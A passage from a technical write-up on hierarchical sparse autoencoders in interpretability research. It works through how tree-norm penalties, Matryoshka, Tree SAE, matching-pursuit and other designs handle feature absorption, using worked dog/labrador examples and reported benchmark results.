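Overlapping groups make it harder to compute the best code. Jenatton and colleagues alternate two steps: they adjust the code to reduce the reconstruction error, and then shrink it. If $u$ is the adjusted code, the shrinkage step has to find the $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|u-v\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(v).$$

For a tree, it is provably enough to visit each group once, after all the groups inside it. The $\ell_2$ version multiplies the weights in the current group by $1-\lambda w_g/\|v_g\|_2$, or sets them to zero if this factor is negative.

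Suppose that $\lambda$ and all $w_g$ are 1, and that the code before shrinkage is 3 for "dog", 5 for "labrador" and 0.6 for "poodle":

| Step | Dog | Labrador | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinkage | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Shrink {labrador} by 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Shrink {poodle} by 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Shrink all three from length 5 to length 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The last row is the exact solution. Starting with the root would give (2.49, 3.15, 0), which is not exact. Processing the leaves first works because the root's step multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change which leaves are zero.

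An L1 penalty of the same strength would shrink the starting code (0.5, 3, 0) to (0, 2, 0), which keeps "labrador" active but sets its parent, "dog", to zero. The tree norm first reduces "labrador" to 2 and then scales both weights to give about (0.26, 1.03, 0), so "dog" remains active.

The $\ell_2$ version takes time proportional to the number of atoms. In one test, Jenatton and colleagues shrank the 262,144 coefficients of an image in 0.013 seconds on one processor core, although unstructured shrinkage was seven to eight times faster. An SAE would not need this algorithm, because its encoder computes the code directly and $\Omega$ could replace the L1 term in the training loss. But the penalty would only encourage the parent to fire, not guarantee it. *Tree SAE* instead builds the rule into the encoder.

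### Results on images and text

Jenatton and colleagues first tested the penalty by removing noise from 12 standard images. They used fixed dictionaries of wavelets, small wave patterns that naturally form a tree from coarse to fine. At a medium noise level, with one family of wavelets, the $\ell_2$ tree norm scored 26.41 decibels and L1 scored 25.30. Each additional decibel means about 20% less squared error.

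They then learned dictionaries from 50,000 image patches of 8 by 8 pixels and used them to fill in missing pixels in other patches. The tree-structured dictionaries had lower errors than flat ones in every setting:

| Missing pixels | Error, flat dictionary | Error, tree-structured dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.186 |
| 70% | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| 90% | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The advantage was greatest when most pixels were missing, where one would expect prior knowledge to help most. Atoms often showed coarse patterns near the root of the tree and fine ones near the leaves.

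For text, they learned 13 topics from 1,714 papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference. Common function words ended up at the root, and the branches separated into fields such as neuroscience and optimisation. When they used topics to tell postings on atheism from those on religion, the tree-structured dictionary was about as accurate as a flat one. Both were more accurate than three other ways of condensing the text, but less accurate than a classifier that used all 13,312 words.

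These results show that a tree can be a useful assumption, but none of them tests whether the atoms match true features. Jenatton and colleagues point out that learned atoms "*self-organize* to match the prior". This helps with filling in images, but it is also a risk for interpretability, because a tree in the dictionary is then no evidence that the network has one. They also report little instability, but they measured it by variation in accuracy and error, which can be small even if different runs learn different atoms.

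### The penalty on dogs and labradors

In the worked example, the tree has "dog" as its root and "labrador" as the only child. A dog of another breed has the code (1, 0) and costs 1 for every $t$. A labrador has the code $(1-t, \sqrt{1+t^2})$, and for $t$ between 0 and 1 its $\ell_2$ penalty is

$$\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + (1+t^2)} + \sqrt{1+t^2}.$$

The table compares this with the other penalties.

| $t$ | L1 | Tree norm, $\ell_2$ | Tree norm, $\ell_\infty$ |
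|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.62 |
| 0 (true pair) | 2.00 | 2.41 | **2.00** |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | **2.30** | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| 1 (full absorption) | **1.41** | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Unlike L1, both versions of the tree norm penalize the true pair less than full absorption. In the $\ell_2$ version, the codes (1, 1) and (0, 1.41) have the same length, so the root's group adds 1.41 to the penalty either way. The child's own group adds 1 for the true pair and 1.41 for the absorbed one. Because the child's coefficient counts in both groups, shifting the parent's contribution onto it raises the total penalty.

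The true pair is still not the $\ell_2$ minimum. The child's own term is lowest at $t=0$, but the root's term is lowest at $t=0.5$, because atoms less than 90° apart reinforce each other and can reach the same activation using a code with a smaller $\ell_2$ norm. The sum is lowest at about $t=0.31$, where the atoms are 73° apart. Over all inputs, this lowers the penalty by only 0.006 relative to the true pair, whereas full absorption lowers L1 by 0.029. But an optimiser that reached the minimum would still learn a "labrador" atom with almost a third of the "dog" direction added.

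The $\ell_\infty$ version is lowest at $t=0$. The true pair has equal weights on a labrador. Raising $t$ increases the child's weight, which is then the largest in both groups, and lowering $t$ below zero increases both weights. This result depends on the parent and child being equally strong. If the child's weight is half the parent's, the $\ell_\infty$ version is lowest at $t=0.75$, where the two latents again have equal weights on a labrador. In the original example, the minimum is also shallow on one side, since $t=0.1$ raises the penalty by only 0.01.

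These preferences come from the sizes of the weights, not from the rule about ancestors. Every dictionary with $t$ below 1 already obeys that rule, because both latents fire on every labrador. Jenatton and colleagues mention a simpler penalty that counts the groups with at least one non-zero weight. On a labrador this count is 2 for every $t$, including full absorption. This penalty removes absorption's advantage under L0, but it leaves all the dictionaries in the family tied.

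### Who is whose parent?

So far the tree's root has been the direction $a$. The tree norm requires one latent to be the parent, but it doesn't specify which direction the parent has to represent. Another dictionary puts the root along $a+b$, the direction of a labrador, and describes other breeds as departures from it. Its best child atom points along about $a - 0.52b$:

| Root of the tree | Cost of another breed | Cost of a labrador |
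|---|---|---|
| $a$, with the best child atom | 1 | 2.30 |
| $a+b$, with the best child atom | 1.63 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is also exact and has non-negative codes. Its root latent fires on every dog, and its child latent fires on every dog except labradors.

If a share $q$ of all dogs are labradors, the average penalty per dog is $(1-q) + 2.30q$ for the first dictionary and $1.63(1-q) + 1.41q$ for the second. The two are equal at $q = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. In the worked example $q$ is 0.2, so the dictionary with the true parent as its root has the lower penalty. Above 41%, the dictionary with the labrador direction as its root has the lower penalty, even though the features that produced the data are still nested in the same way.

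The penalty on an activation along the root's direction equals its length, and the penalty on any other activation exceeds its length by the same factor in both dictionaries. The total penalty is therefore lower when the root is the direction with the greater total length of activations. A labrador's activation is $\sqrt2$ times as long as another dog's, so the threshold is below one half. If the child's weight were eight times the parent's, as it might be for a specific word within a general spelling feature, the threshold would be only 11%.

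A tree penalty can also impose a hierarchy on features that are only correlated. Suppose rain and umbrellas, with directions $a$ and $b$, each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%. If the tree requires one to be the parent of the other, and weights can be negative, as in the image experiments, the true directions have an average $\ell_2$ penalty of 0.54. A general atom along $a+b$ with a child along $a-b$ has a penalty of 0.48, so the penalty would favour a parent for "rain or umbrellas" that isn't in the data. If each true direction had its own one-node tree, the penalty would be 0.40.

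Comparing penalties would not work as a way to choose between trees. With all $w_g$ equal to 1, splitting every tree into single nodes turns $\Omega$ into L1, which is never larger than the tree norm for the same code. Choosing the tree with the lowest penalty would therefore remove the hierarchy and bring back absorption.

The penalty does not determine the tree, so the tree has to come from another source. Jenatton and colleagues specified its shape beforehand and chose among 21 shapes by their error on separate image patches. In *Tree-guided group lasso for multi-response regression with structured sparsity* (Kim and Xing, 2009), a related method for genetics, the tree comes either from experts or from clustering the data. Clustering an existing SAE's latents by how they fire could reproduce the SAE's mistakes. If "labrador" has fully absorbed "dog", the two latents never fire together,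 so their firing would not identify one as the parent of the other. *Tree SAE* reassigns children to parents during training, and argues that overlapping firing alone does not establish that two latents are related.

### Group weights and several parents

The $\ell_2$ minimum also depends on the choice of the factors $w_g$. In the worked example, doubling the factor for the child's own group moves the minimum from $t=0.31$ to $t=0.22$. No finite factor moves it to zero, and a larger factor makes the child more likely to disappear from the code.

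The penalty on deep nodes can already be too strong. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, show that even in a tree of one parent and one child, the child's weight can be set to zero through either its own group or its parent's. Deeper nodes belong to more groups, so their weights can be set to zero in more ways. Kim and Xing therefore choose each group's factor so that the total penalty is the same for every coefficient.

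Yan and Bien compare the tree norm with an alternative, the *latent overlapping group lasso*, that avoids the extra shrinkage. Its groups contain a node and its ancestors, and it splits the code into one part per group so that the total penalty is as small as possible. It produces the same patterns of zeros. But if the factors are 1 for {dog} and $\sqrt2$ for {dog, labrador}, in line with Yan and Bien's illustration, the penalty for a labrador is 2 under both the true pair and full absorption. The minimum is 1.73, at $t=0.5$. The tree norm's double penalty on the child may be a drawback in regression, but in this example it gives the true pair a lower penalty than the absorbed one.

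Many concepts do not fit into a tree because they have several parents. "Police dog", for example, belongs under both "police" and "dog". Yan and Bien handle such cases with a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from parents to children and never form a loop. A child can be active only if all its parents are. The groups of "police" and "dog" overlap without one containing the other, so the single pass from leaves to root no longer applies. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) reports that the shrinkage step is harder for such groups but still efficient in the $\ell_\infty$ version. *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure* (2020) reports that in deep graphs, the group lasso is very likely to set the deeper variables to zero.

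Other concepts need only one of several parents. A latent for the word "bark" might occur with "dog" or with "tree". The tree norm cannot express this, because if it allows two sets of active latents, it also allows their intersection. If it allows {dog, bark} and {tree, bark}, it must also allow {bark} alone. The latent overlapping version could express this, since it combines allowed sets by union.

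### Blocks of features that vary together

Groups can also describe features without a parent, such as two that always occur together but with varying strengths. Putting their latents in a block and using the ordinary group lasso can determine the plane that the block spans, but not the atoms within it.

Let $D_g$ contain the atoms of a block, all perpendicular to each other, and let $Q$ be any rotation. Then

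$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q)(Q^\top z_g), \qquad \|Q^\top z_g\|_2 = \|z_g\|_2.$$

The rotated atoms reconstruct the same activations at the same penalty. For example, the activation $3a+4b$ has the code (3, 4) in terms of $a$ and $b$, and the code (4.95, 0.71) in terms of $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. Both codes have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5.66, respectively.

The plane itself may be identifiable in the same way as a single atom, from activations that share only this block, if the atoms are distinct enough and the weights within the block vary enough to span the plane. Runs could then agree on the subspace but disagree on every latent in it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports this pattern.

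Two conditions limit the tie between rotations. If codes have to be non-negative, rotations that need negative weights are impossible. If the data also extend all the way to $a$ and $b$, and the plane has no other atoms, then $a$ and $b$ are the only perpendicular pair left. The tie also requires the atoms in a block to stay perpendicular. Otherwise the penalty is lower for atoms that lean towards each other, as it was for the root's group in the worked example. In the extreme case, two copies of the same atom would share its weight equally and reduce the block's penalty by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

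## Sparse autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

A tree penalty requires a tree specified in advance, and it can still put the wrong direction at the root. Several recent SAEs instead build a hierarchy into the training loss or the encoder, and learn each latent's place in it during training. Each design favours some of the equivalent dictionaries over others, and the worked example shows which ones.

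### Matryoshka SAEs

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested *prefixes* of this order at once. A prefix consists of the first $m$ latents, and each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Leaving out the offset, the loss is

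$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - D_{1:m}\, z_{1:m} \big\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths. The encoder computes only one code, and every prefix uses the first part of it. If an early latent stays off because a later one covers the case, the short prefixes pay for it.

Take the worked example with two latents and two prefixes, and let the first atom be $a$. With mixing parameter $t$, the "dog" latent has weight $1-t$ on a labrador, which leaves $ta + b$ for the other latent. The first latent alone therefore has a squared error of $1+t^2$ on every labrador. Both latents together have none, so the average loss is

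$$0.05\,(1+t^2).$$

This is lowest for the true pair, at $t=0$. It rules out negative values of $t$ as well as positive ones, which neither L0 nor non-negative codes could do.

A sparsity penalty still favors absorption, but an L1 penalty no longer makes it complete. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 on both prefixes and the first atom fixed at $a$, the minimum moves only to about $t=0.1$, whereas the ordinary L1 loss moves it to 1. Under a limit on L0, full absorption still frees a place for another latent, but it adds the parent's squared weight to the error of every prefix that contains the parent without the child. If both latents enter in the same prefix, no prefix adds this error, so the parent is not protected from absorption.

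### Hedging in the short prefixes

The true pair has the lowest loss of any dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly, but a dictionary with a small reconstruction error can have a lower loss. On its own, the first latent acts as a one-latent SAE, whose best atom is the hedged mixture $a+0.24b$. The loss on the second prefix pulls that atom back towards $a$, because a non-negative second latent can't remove the unwanted $b$ from the reconstructions of other breeds.

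| First atom | Second atom | Error, first latent alone | Error, both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a+b$ (full absorption) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| $a$ | $b$ (true pair) | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| $a+0.24b$ | $b-0.24a$ | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| $a+0.12b$ | $b-0.12a$ | 0.041 | 0.003 | **0.044** |

At the minimum, the "dog" atom contains some "labrador" and the "labrador" atom contains a negative amount of "dog". Both atoms are wrong, but the SAEBench absorption score for this dictionary is exactly 0, as it is for negative values of $t$.

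The atoms mix more when more prefixes leave the child out. With five equally weighted prefixes and the parent in the first, the parent's atom contains 0.05 of $b$ if the child enters in the second prefix and 0.19 if it enters only in the fifth. Giving the short prefixes less weight would reduce the mixing, and any positive weight still breaks the tie in favour of the true pair.

I expect some hedging in Matryoshka SAEs trained on language models. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, within the range where *Feature Hedging* found the most hedging in ordinary SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. This evidence is indirect because, in a Matryoshka SAE, the longer prefixes also train the early latents.

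As with the tree norm, the labrador direction can take the parent's place. If the child's weight is $s$ times the parent's, putting the labrador direction first gives a lower loss than the true pair when labradors make up more than $1/(2+s^2)$ of all dogs. This threshold is a third for equal weights and 1.5% if the child is eight times as strong. The best direction for a prefix is the one that removes the most error, which may not be the most general concept.

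### What Matryoshka SAEs learn

Bussmann and colleagues first trained a Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary one on synthetic data with a tree of features, using 20 latents and an L1 penalty. They drew new prefix lengths for the Matryoshka SAE at random in every training step, so for any two latents, some prefixes included only the earlier one. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents did not fire when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, each latent fired with its own feature and its atom matched the true direction, apart from small overlaps with other features.

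The second test used a small language model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

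On Gemma-2-2B they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five fixed prefixes, which scored slightly better than random ones. At an average L0 of 40, the comparison with a BatchTopK SAE was as follows:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption on the first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their reconstruction was two percentage points worse, as one would expect without absorption, which saves latents. They were also better at removing one concept without damaging others. On almost all measures, their scores held steady or improved as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, while those of other designs often fell.

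The drop in absorption is large, and the toy experiment shows that the intended mechanism works. But the first-letter test can't detect the mixing in the last row of the earlier table. The fixed prefixes also don't protect a parent and child when both are common enough to be among the first 2,048 latents.

### Making the child wait for the parent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* adds explicit links. Its latents are in layers, and each latent either stands alone or has one parent in an earlier layer. The encoder first computes the usual scores, then sets a child to zero wherever its parent is off:

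$$z_i^* = z_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,z_{\text{parent}(i)}^* > 0\,].$$

This *gating* rules out full absorption for any linked pair, since the "labrador" latent can't fire unless the "dog" latent does. Like the tree norm's rule about ancestors, it still allows every $t$ below 1, and the loss determines which one is learned. *Tree SAE* requires the first layer to reconstruct the activation on its own, then the first two together, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with one prefix per layer, so it favours $t=0$ for the same reason, with the same small amount of hedging.

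The links change during training. Every few thousand steps, the procedure adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs where each potential parent fires, then assigns children to parents so that the error per child is as even as possible. If two parents have errors of 9 and 4 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets two and the second gets one. Only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move to a new parent. In a four-layer SAE with an L0 of 32, reassignment left almost no latents dead, whereas 8% of the third layer stayed dead without it.

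Reallocation assigns spare latents to parents with unexplained error, and each new child learns whatever reduces that error. This is a sensible way to use spare latents, but a child's placement under a parent is weak evidence that its concept belongs under the parent's.

### Firing together is not enough

A common way to find a hierarchy in an ordinary SAE is to look for pairs in which one latent almost never fires without the other. *Tree SAE* calls this *activation coverage* and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for a parent–child relation.

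The clearest counterexample comes from a two-layer Tree SAE on GPT-2 small. One latent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It has three children by activation coverage. Two respond to more specific time words, one of them to "Monday", but the third responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent fires only weakly on those political words, but a test for whether its weight is above zero counts a weak, accidental response the same as a strong one. The encoder's gate has the same weakness.

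A latent that fires very often causes a similar problem. Another Tree SAE has a latent with no discernible meaning that is active on 20% of tokens. Most of the interpretable but rarely active latents pass the coverage test as its children. This resembles Dorrell's experiments on unfamiliar text, where a latent became the parent of unrelated ones merely because it fired widely.

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a *reconstruction condition*. It trains a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and requires the parent and child atoms to align with the probe's direction. The political latent fails this condition because the "time" atom aligns poorly with the political latent's probe. The reconstruction condition isn't enough alone either, because it makes a latent for the prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" look like a better parent for "Monday" than "time" does. Activation coverage is needed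 to exclude the prefix latent.

The result depends on the probe's direction. In the worked example, a probe direction equal to the average labrador minus the average of everything else would have a large component along $a$, and the true pair would pass. But the linear probe that separates labradors from all other inputs by the widest margin points along $b$, because only $b$ distinguishes labradors from other dogs. Its cosine with the "dog" atom is 0, so the true parent would fail. The condition can identify pairs that share a direction, but it may reject a true parent whose direction doesn't help to pick out the child.

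### How Tree SAEs compare

The main comparison in *Tree SAE* used SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 levels from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs performed about equally well on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK. Averaged across widths, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, with an advantage at about 6,000 latents and little difference at 49,000. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either alternative, so gating doesn't have to make reconstruction less accurate.

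The largest difference was in the number of valid parent–child pairs, of which Tree SAEs had substantially more than the others. For 100 sampled parents per SAE, a pair counted as valid if the atoms of parent and child were both among the five best aligned with the child's probe. This partly tests whether the design meets its own definition, since the loss exists to satisfy the reconstruction condition. The built-in links were only slightly better than links inferred afterwards from which latents in the same SAE fire together, so most of the improvement must come from the latents that the training produces, and relatively little from the recorded tree.

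In pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between parent and child was 0.044 for a Tree SAE and 0.060 for a TopK SAE. The average for two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions is about 0.03, so the linked atoms are nearly perpendicular, as the true pair would be. But a pair with full absorption never has perfect coverage, so this comparison leaves out the cases where the designs should differ most. The limitations listed in the paper include a large number of dead latents and links that still violate the reconstruction condition.

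### Matching-pursuit SAEs

The designs so far compute all the scores at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder that works in steps, based on a classical method called *matching pursuit*. The encoder picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just used.

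This favours dictionaries in which a parent and child are perpendicular. Costa and colleagues call the property *conditional orthogonality*, meaning that atoms at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but atoms at the same level need not be. They take the idea from earlier work on how language models represent categories.

In the worked example, the dictionaries in the continuous family no longer all reconstruct equally well when the encoder takes two steps. The true pair reconstructs a labrador exactly, using one atom per step. At $t=0.5$ the encoder picks the "labrador" atom first and gives it too much weight, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 after the second step. At $t=-1$ the error is 0.5. Full absorption also reconstructs a labrador exactly, in only one step. But if the two features' weights vary separately, only the true pair remains exact. The absorbed pair leaves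 an error of 0.06 on $a+0.5b$ after two steps.

So the rule selects the true pair if the encoder has enough steps, the weights vary, and the true directions are perpendicular. If the encoder has too few steps, the rule selects full absorption, because one step then reconstructs more of a labrador input than it would with any other dictionary.

The published results are mixed. Costa and colleagues built synthetic data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate, but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true directions didn't have. Hedging would produce such overlaps, because if the "dog" atom contains a little of every breed, the "labrador" atom has to subtract the poodle part. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps within them, as long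 as siblings were not too similar.

On GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best of all the designs tested but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and their latents were harder to interpret. Too few steps might explain the absorption. In *SynthSAEBench*, such SAEs exploited accidental overlaps, which may explain why good reconstruction didn't lead to better scores.

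On four image models, Costa and colleagues again found better reconstruction at the same sparsity. Atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary than in other SAEs, but those active together on one input overlapped less, so the sequential encoder seems to work as designed. These results don't show whether the atoms it picks are parents and children in any meaningful sense, and the design records no links that one could check. Costa and colleagues present it as a tool for studying the assumptions built into an encoder, not as a superior SAE.

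### A small SAE under each latent

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) fix the tree in advance. A TopK SAE forms the top level, and each of its latents has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 *sublatents*. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent fires, works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions, and activates one sublatent at a time. The idea is that "corgi" equals "dog" plus whatever is specific to corgis, and these two parts are the true pair in the worked example.

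The architecture alone doesn't enforce this, because a sublatent could still contain part of the parent. The loss therefore adds a tenth of the error from the top level alone. If we ignore the other penalties, a weight this small would leave only 0.02 of $b$ in the "dog" atom, compared with 0.12 when both prefixes have equal weight.

Muchane and colleagues trained it on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B on multilingual Wikipedia text. It reconstructed the activations much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. This comparison favors the hierarchical SAE, since 32 top-level latents can activate 32 sublatents as well, and the total number of atoms is many times larger. More interestingly, absorption was lower and grew more slowly with width. The top-level latents were also less language-specific. When the same sentence appeared in English and French,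 the sets of eight strongest latents differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE, and the other five language pairs showed the same pattern.

Some of the learned families are easy to recognise, such as a "marriage" latent with sublatents for "divorce" and "engagement". In others, the sublatent isn't a kind of its parent, as with "Stanford" under "Bay Area", where the relation is location. The gate makes every sublatent depend on its parent, so this dependence isn't evidence about the network.

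### A forest of splitting latents

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy and try to record it. They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Every 5,000 steps, each latent gets the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest match. An extra loss then asks a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions:

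$$\Big\| z_p d_p - \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{children}} z_c d_c \Big\|_2^2.$$

Training also replaces a parent by its children at random, which pushes them towards being interchangeable.

This favours a different dictionary from all the designs above. If "labrador" is to replace "dog" on a labrador, its atom has to include the parent's direction, so it should be close to $a+b$. The smaller SAE, one level up, still contains the general direction, and the child's atom repeats it.

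Luo and colleagues found that, on Gemma-2-2B, parent and child features fired together more consistently than in a forest assembled afterwards from separately trained SAEs. A language-model judge also accepted more of the pairs as real hierarchies. A child can still fire without its parent. Reconstruction barely changed, with 71.0% of variance explained at the largest width, compared with 71.2% for the baseline.

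The absorption result is harder to interpret. The largest SAE in the forest scored 0.922 and its baseline 0.844 (higher is better), although the design does not aim to reduce absorption. One possible reason is that a general latent in the large SAE may be the only child of a general latent in the small one. The extra loss then requires it to match its parent in every case, including those that a more specific latent might otherwise absorb.

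### Do the designs find the same tree?

The rules differ enough that agreement on the atoms would be surprising:

| Design | What ties the child to the parent | Preferred "labrador" atom |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | The parent has to reconstruct without the child | $b$, minus a little of $a$ |
| Tree SAE | The same, and the child needs the parent to fire | $b$, minus a little of $a$ |
| Matching pursuit | The child describes what the parent leaves over | $b$, given enough steps |
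| Sublatents | The child runs only when the parent fires | close to $b$ |
| Forest | The children's total has to match the parent | $a+b$ |

Costa and colleagues' synthetic experiment confirms that two hierarchical designs can learn different atoms from the same tree. Even one design may learn different latents each time it is trained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the Matryoshka constraint keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones return in another run or at another sparsity level. The experimenter also shapes the tree by choosing the number of levels and the number of latents in each. Similar benchmark scores can't show that two trees agree, because the scores don't compare parent-child links across dictionaries. A direct test would match the latents of two SAEs and count how many of these links appear in both.

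Lower absorption suggests that an SAE better matches the hierarchy chosen for the test, which here is based on spelling. It does not show that the network treats the parent and child as separate units, or that the same SAE has found the right hierarchy for other concepts, such as dogs.

Bussmann and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into Gemma. Matryoshka SAEs with a larger L0 did about as little damage to the model's predictions as competing SAEs, despite reconstructing activations less accurately. They suggest that the latents may capture the model's own representations better. This could be true of the dictionary as a whole, but the test can't distinguish a parent–child pair from its absorbed version, because both give the network the same reconstruction.

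## Whether downstream computation singles out one dictionary

Activations alone don't determine whether the child's atom should represent only what distinguishes a labrador from other dogs or everything about a labrador, including what it shares with them. Many researchers hope to settle this by looking at what later layers compute from the activations. On this view, the right features are the quantities those layers use, and other directions that add up to the same vectors are wrong. The interventions in *HiPACE* couldn't settle the question, because the network responded to both parent and child directions.

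### The same activation gives the same output

Let $f$ stand for everything the network does after the layer that the dictionary describes. If two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ reconstruct an activation identically, then

$$Dz = D'z' \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(Dz) = f(D'z').$$

The true pair $\{a, b\}$ and the fully absorbed pair $\{a, c\}$, with $c = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, both reconstruct $0$, $a$ and $a+b$ exactly. Later layers receive the same input whichever dictionary is used, so comparing predictions, losses or generated text can't distinguish the two.

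Downstream information helps to choose a dictionary only if we also assume something about how individual latents should relate to the later computation. For example, we could assume that each latent should affect few later units, or that removing a latent should have a clean effect. The worked example is small enough to check which dictionary we would choose under each assumption.

### Counting connections

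Suppose a later unit responds to the activation through a direction $r$, so that it receives $r^\top x$. An atom $d$ contributes to this unit only if $r^\top d$ is not zero, and each such contribution counts as one connection. The number of connections depends on what the later units read:

| Directions that two later units read | Connections with $\{a, b\}$ | Connections with $\{a, c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
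| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 3 |
| $b$ and $a-b$ | 3 | 2 |

In the top row, the unit that reads $a$ receives input from both $a$ and $c$, so the absorbed dictionary needs an extra connection. In the bottom row, the unit that reads $a-b$ detects a parent without its child, here a dog that isn't a labrador. The two components of $c$ cancel, so $c$ contributes nothing to this unit, and the true pair needs the extra connection instead.

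So the network's weights can single out one dictionary, but not always the one with the features that produced the data. Units that read $b$ have one connection under either dictionary, so when there are many later units, the true pair has fewer connections overall if more units read $a$ than $a-b$. Other values of the mixing parameter can also give the fewest connections. A unit that reads $a - sb$ has a connection of strength $t-s$ to the atom $b+ta$ (before scaling), which disappears when $t = s$. If a network had units for $b$ and $a - 0.5b$, counting connections would select the half-absorbed dictionary.

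One could accept this result and define the right dictionary as whichever one the network uses most simply, even if someone built the data from different features. That definition is reasonable, but it requires the weights to fall into a clear pattern. Connections in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff below which they count as absent. At $t = 0.1$, the unwanted connection to a unit that reads $a$ has a strength of only 0.1, which would fall below a generous cutoff.

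The network's weights help less with features that always occur together. If the opening and closing bracket features are always equally active, a unit that reads $a$ and one that reads $b$ receive the same input on all the data. The two units have different weights, but training never favored one version over the other, so the difference may be accidental.

### Removing a latent

Two dictionaries can also predict different results for an intervention. Suppose the child's latent is set to zero in a labrador's activation, $a+b$. With the true pair, this leaves $a$, the activation of an ordinary dog. The absorbed pair leaves nothing, because its "labrador" latent was supplying the whole activation. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the intervention leaves $(1-t)a$. The later layers therefore receive different inputs, and their outputs can differ.

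But this test depends on which outcome the experimenter considers correct. The true pair passes if removing "labrador" should leave a dog of unknown breed, and the absorbed pair passes if it should remove the animal entirely. Both goals are sensible. We can observe what the network does with $a$ and with $0$, but that doesn't tell us which of them the experimenter meant by removing a labrador.

Requiring an ablation to leave an activation that the network also produces by itself seems neutral, but only full absorption satisfies this rule for every latent. Removing "dog" from a labrador's activation in the true pair leaves $b$, which never occurs in the data. In the absorbed pair, the "dog" latent is already off, so removing it changes nothing. The true pair also passes if removing a parent must remove its children, as *Tree SAE*'s gate would, but that requirement builds the hierarchy into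 the test.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. So the model's preference depended on the neurons' output, but there was no evidence that this output carried information specific to the question. An SAE latent that is almost always on could produce the same difference between the two tests.

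An intervention can distinguish the dictionaries only if it changes part of a code rather than all of it. Replacing a labrador's entire code with a poodle's would produce the poodle's activation with either dictionary.

### End-to-end SAEs

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, brought the network's output into SAE training. They replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network unchanged, and minimise

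$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1.$$

Here $y$ is the network's original distribution over next tokens, $\hat y$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted, and KL divergence measures how much they differ. The SAE no longer has to reproduce the activation itself. In a second version, the loss also includes the squared error in the activations of all later layers.

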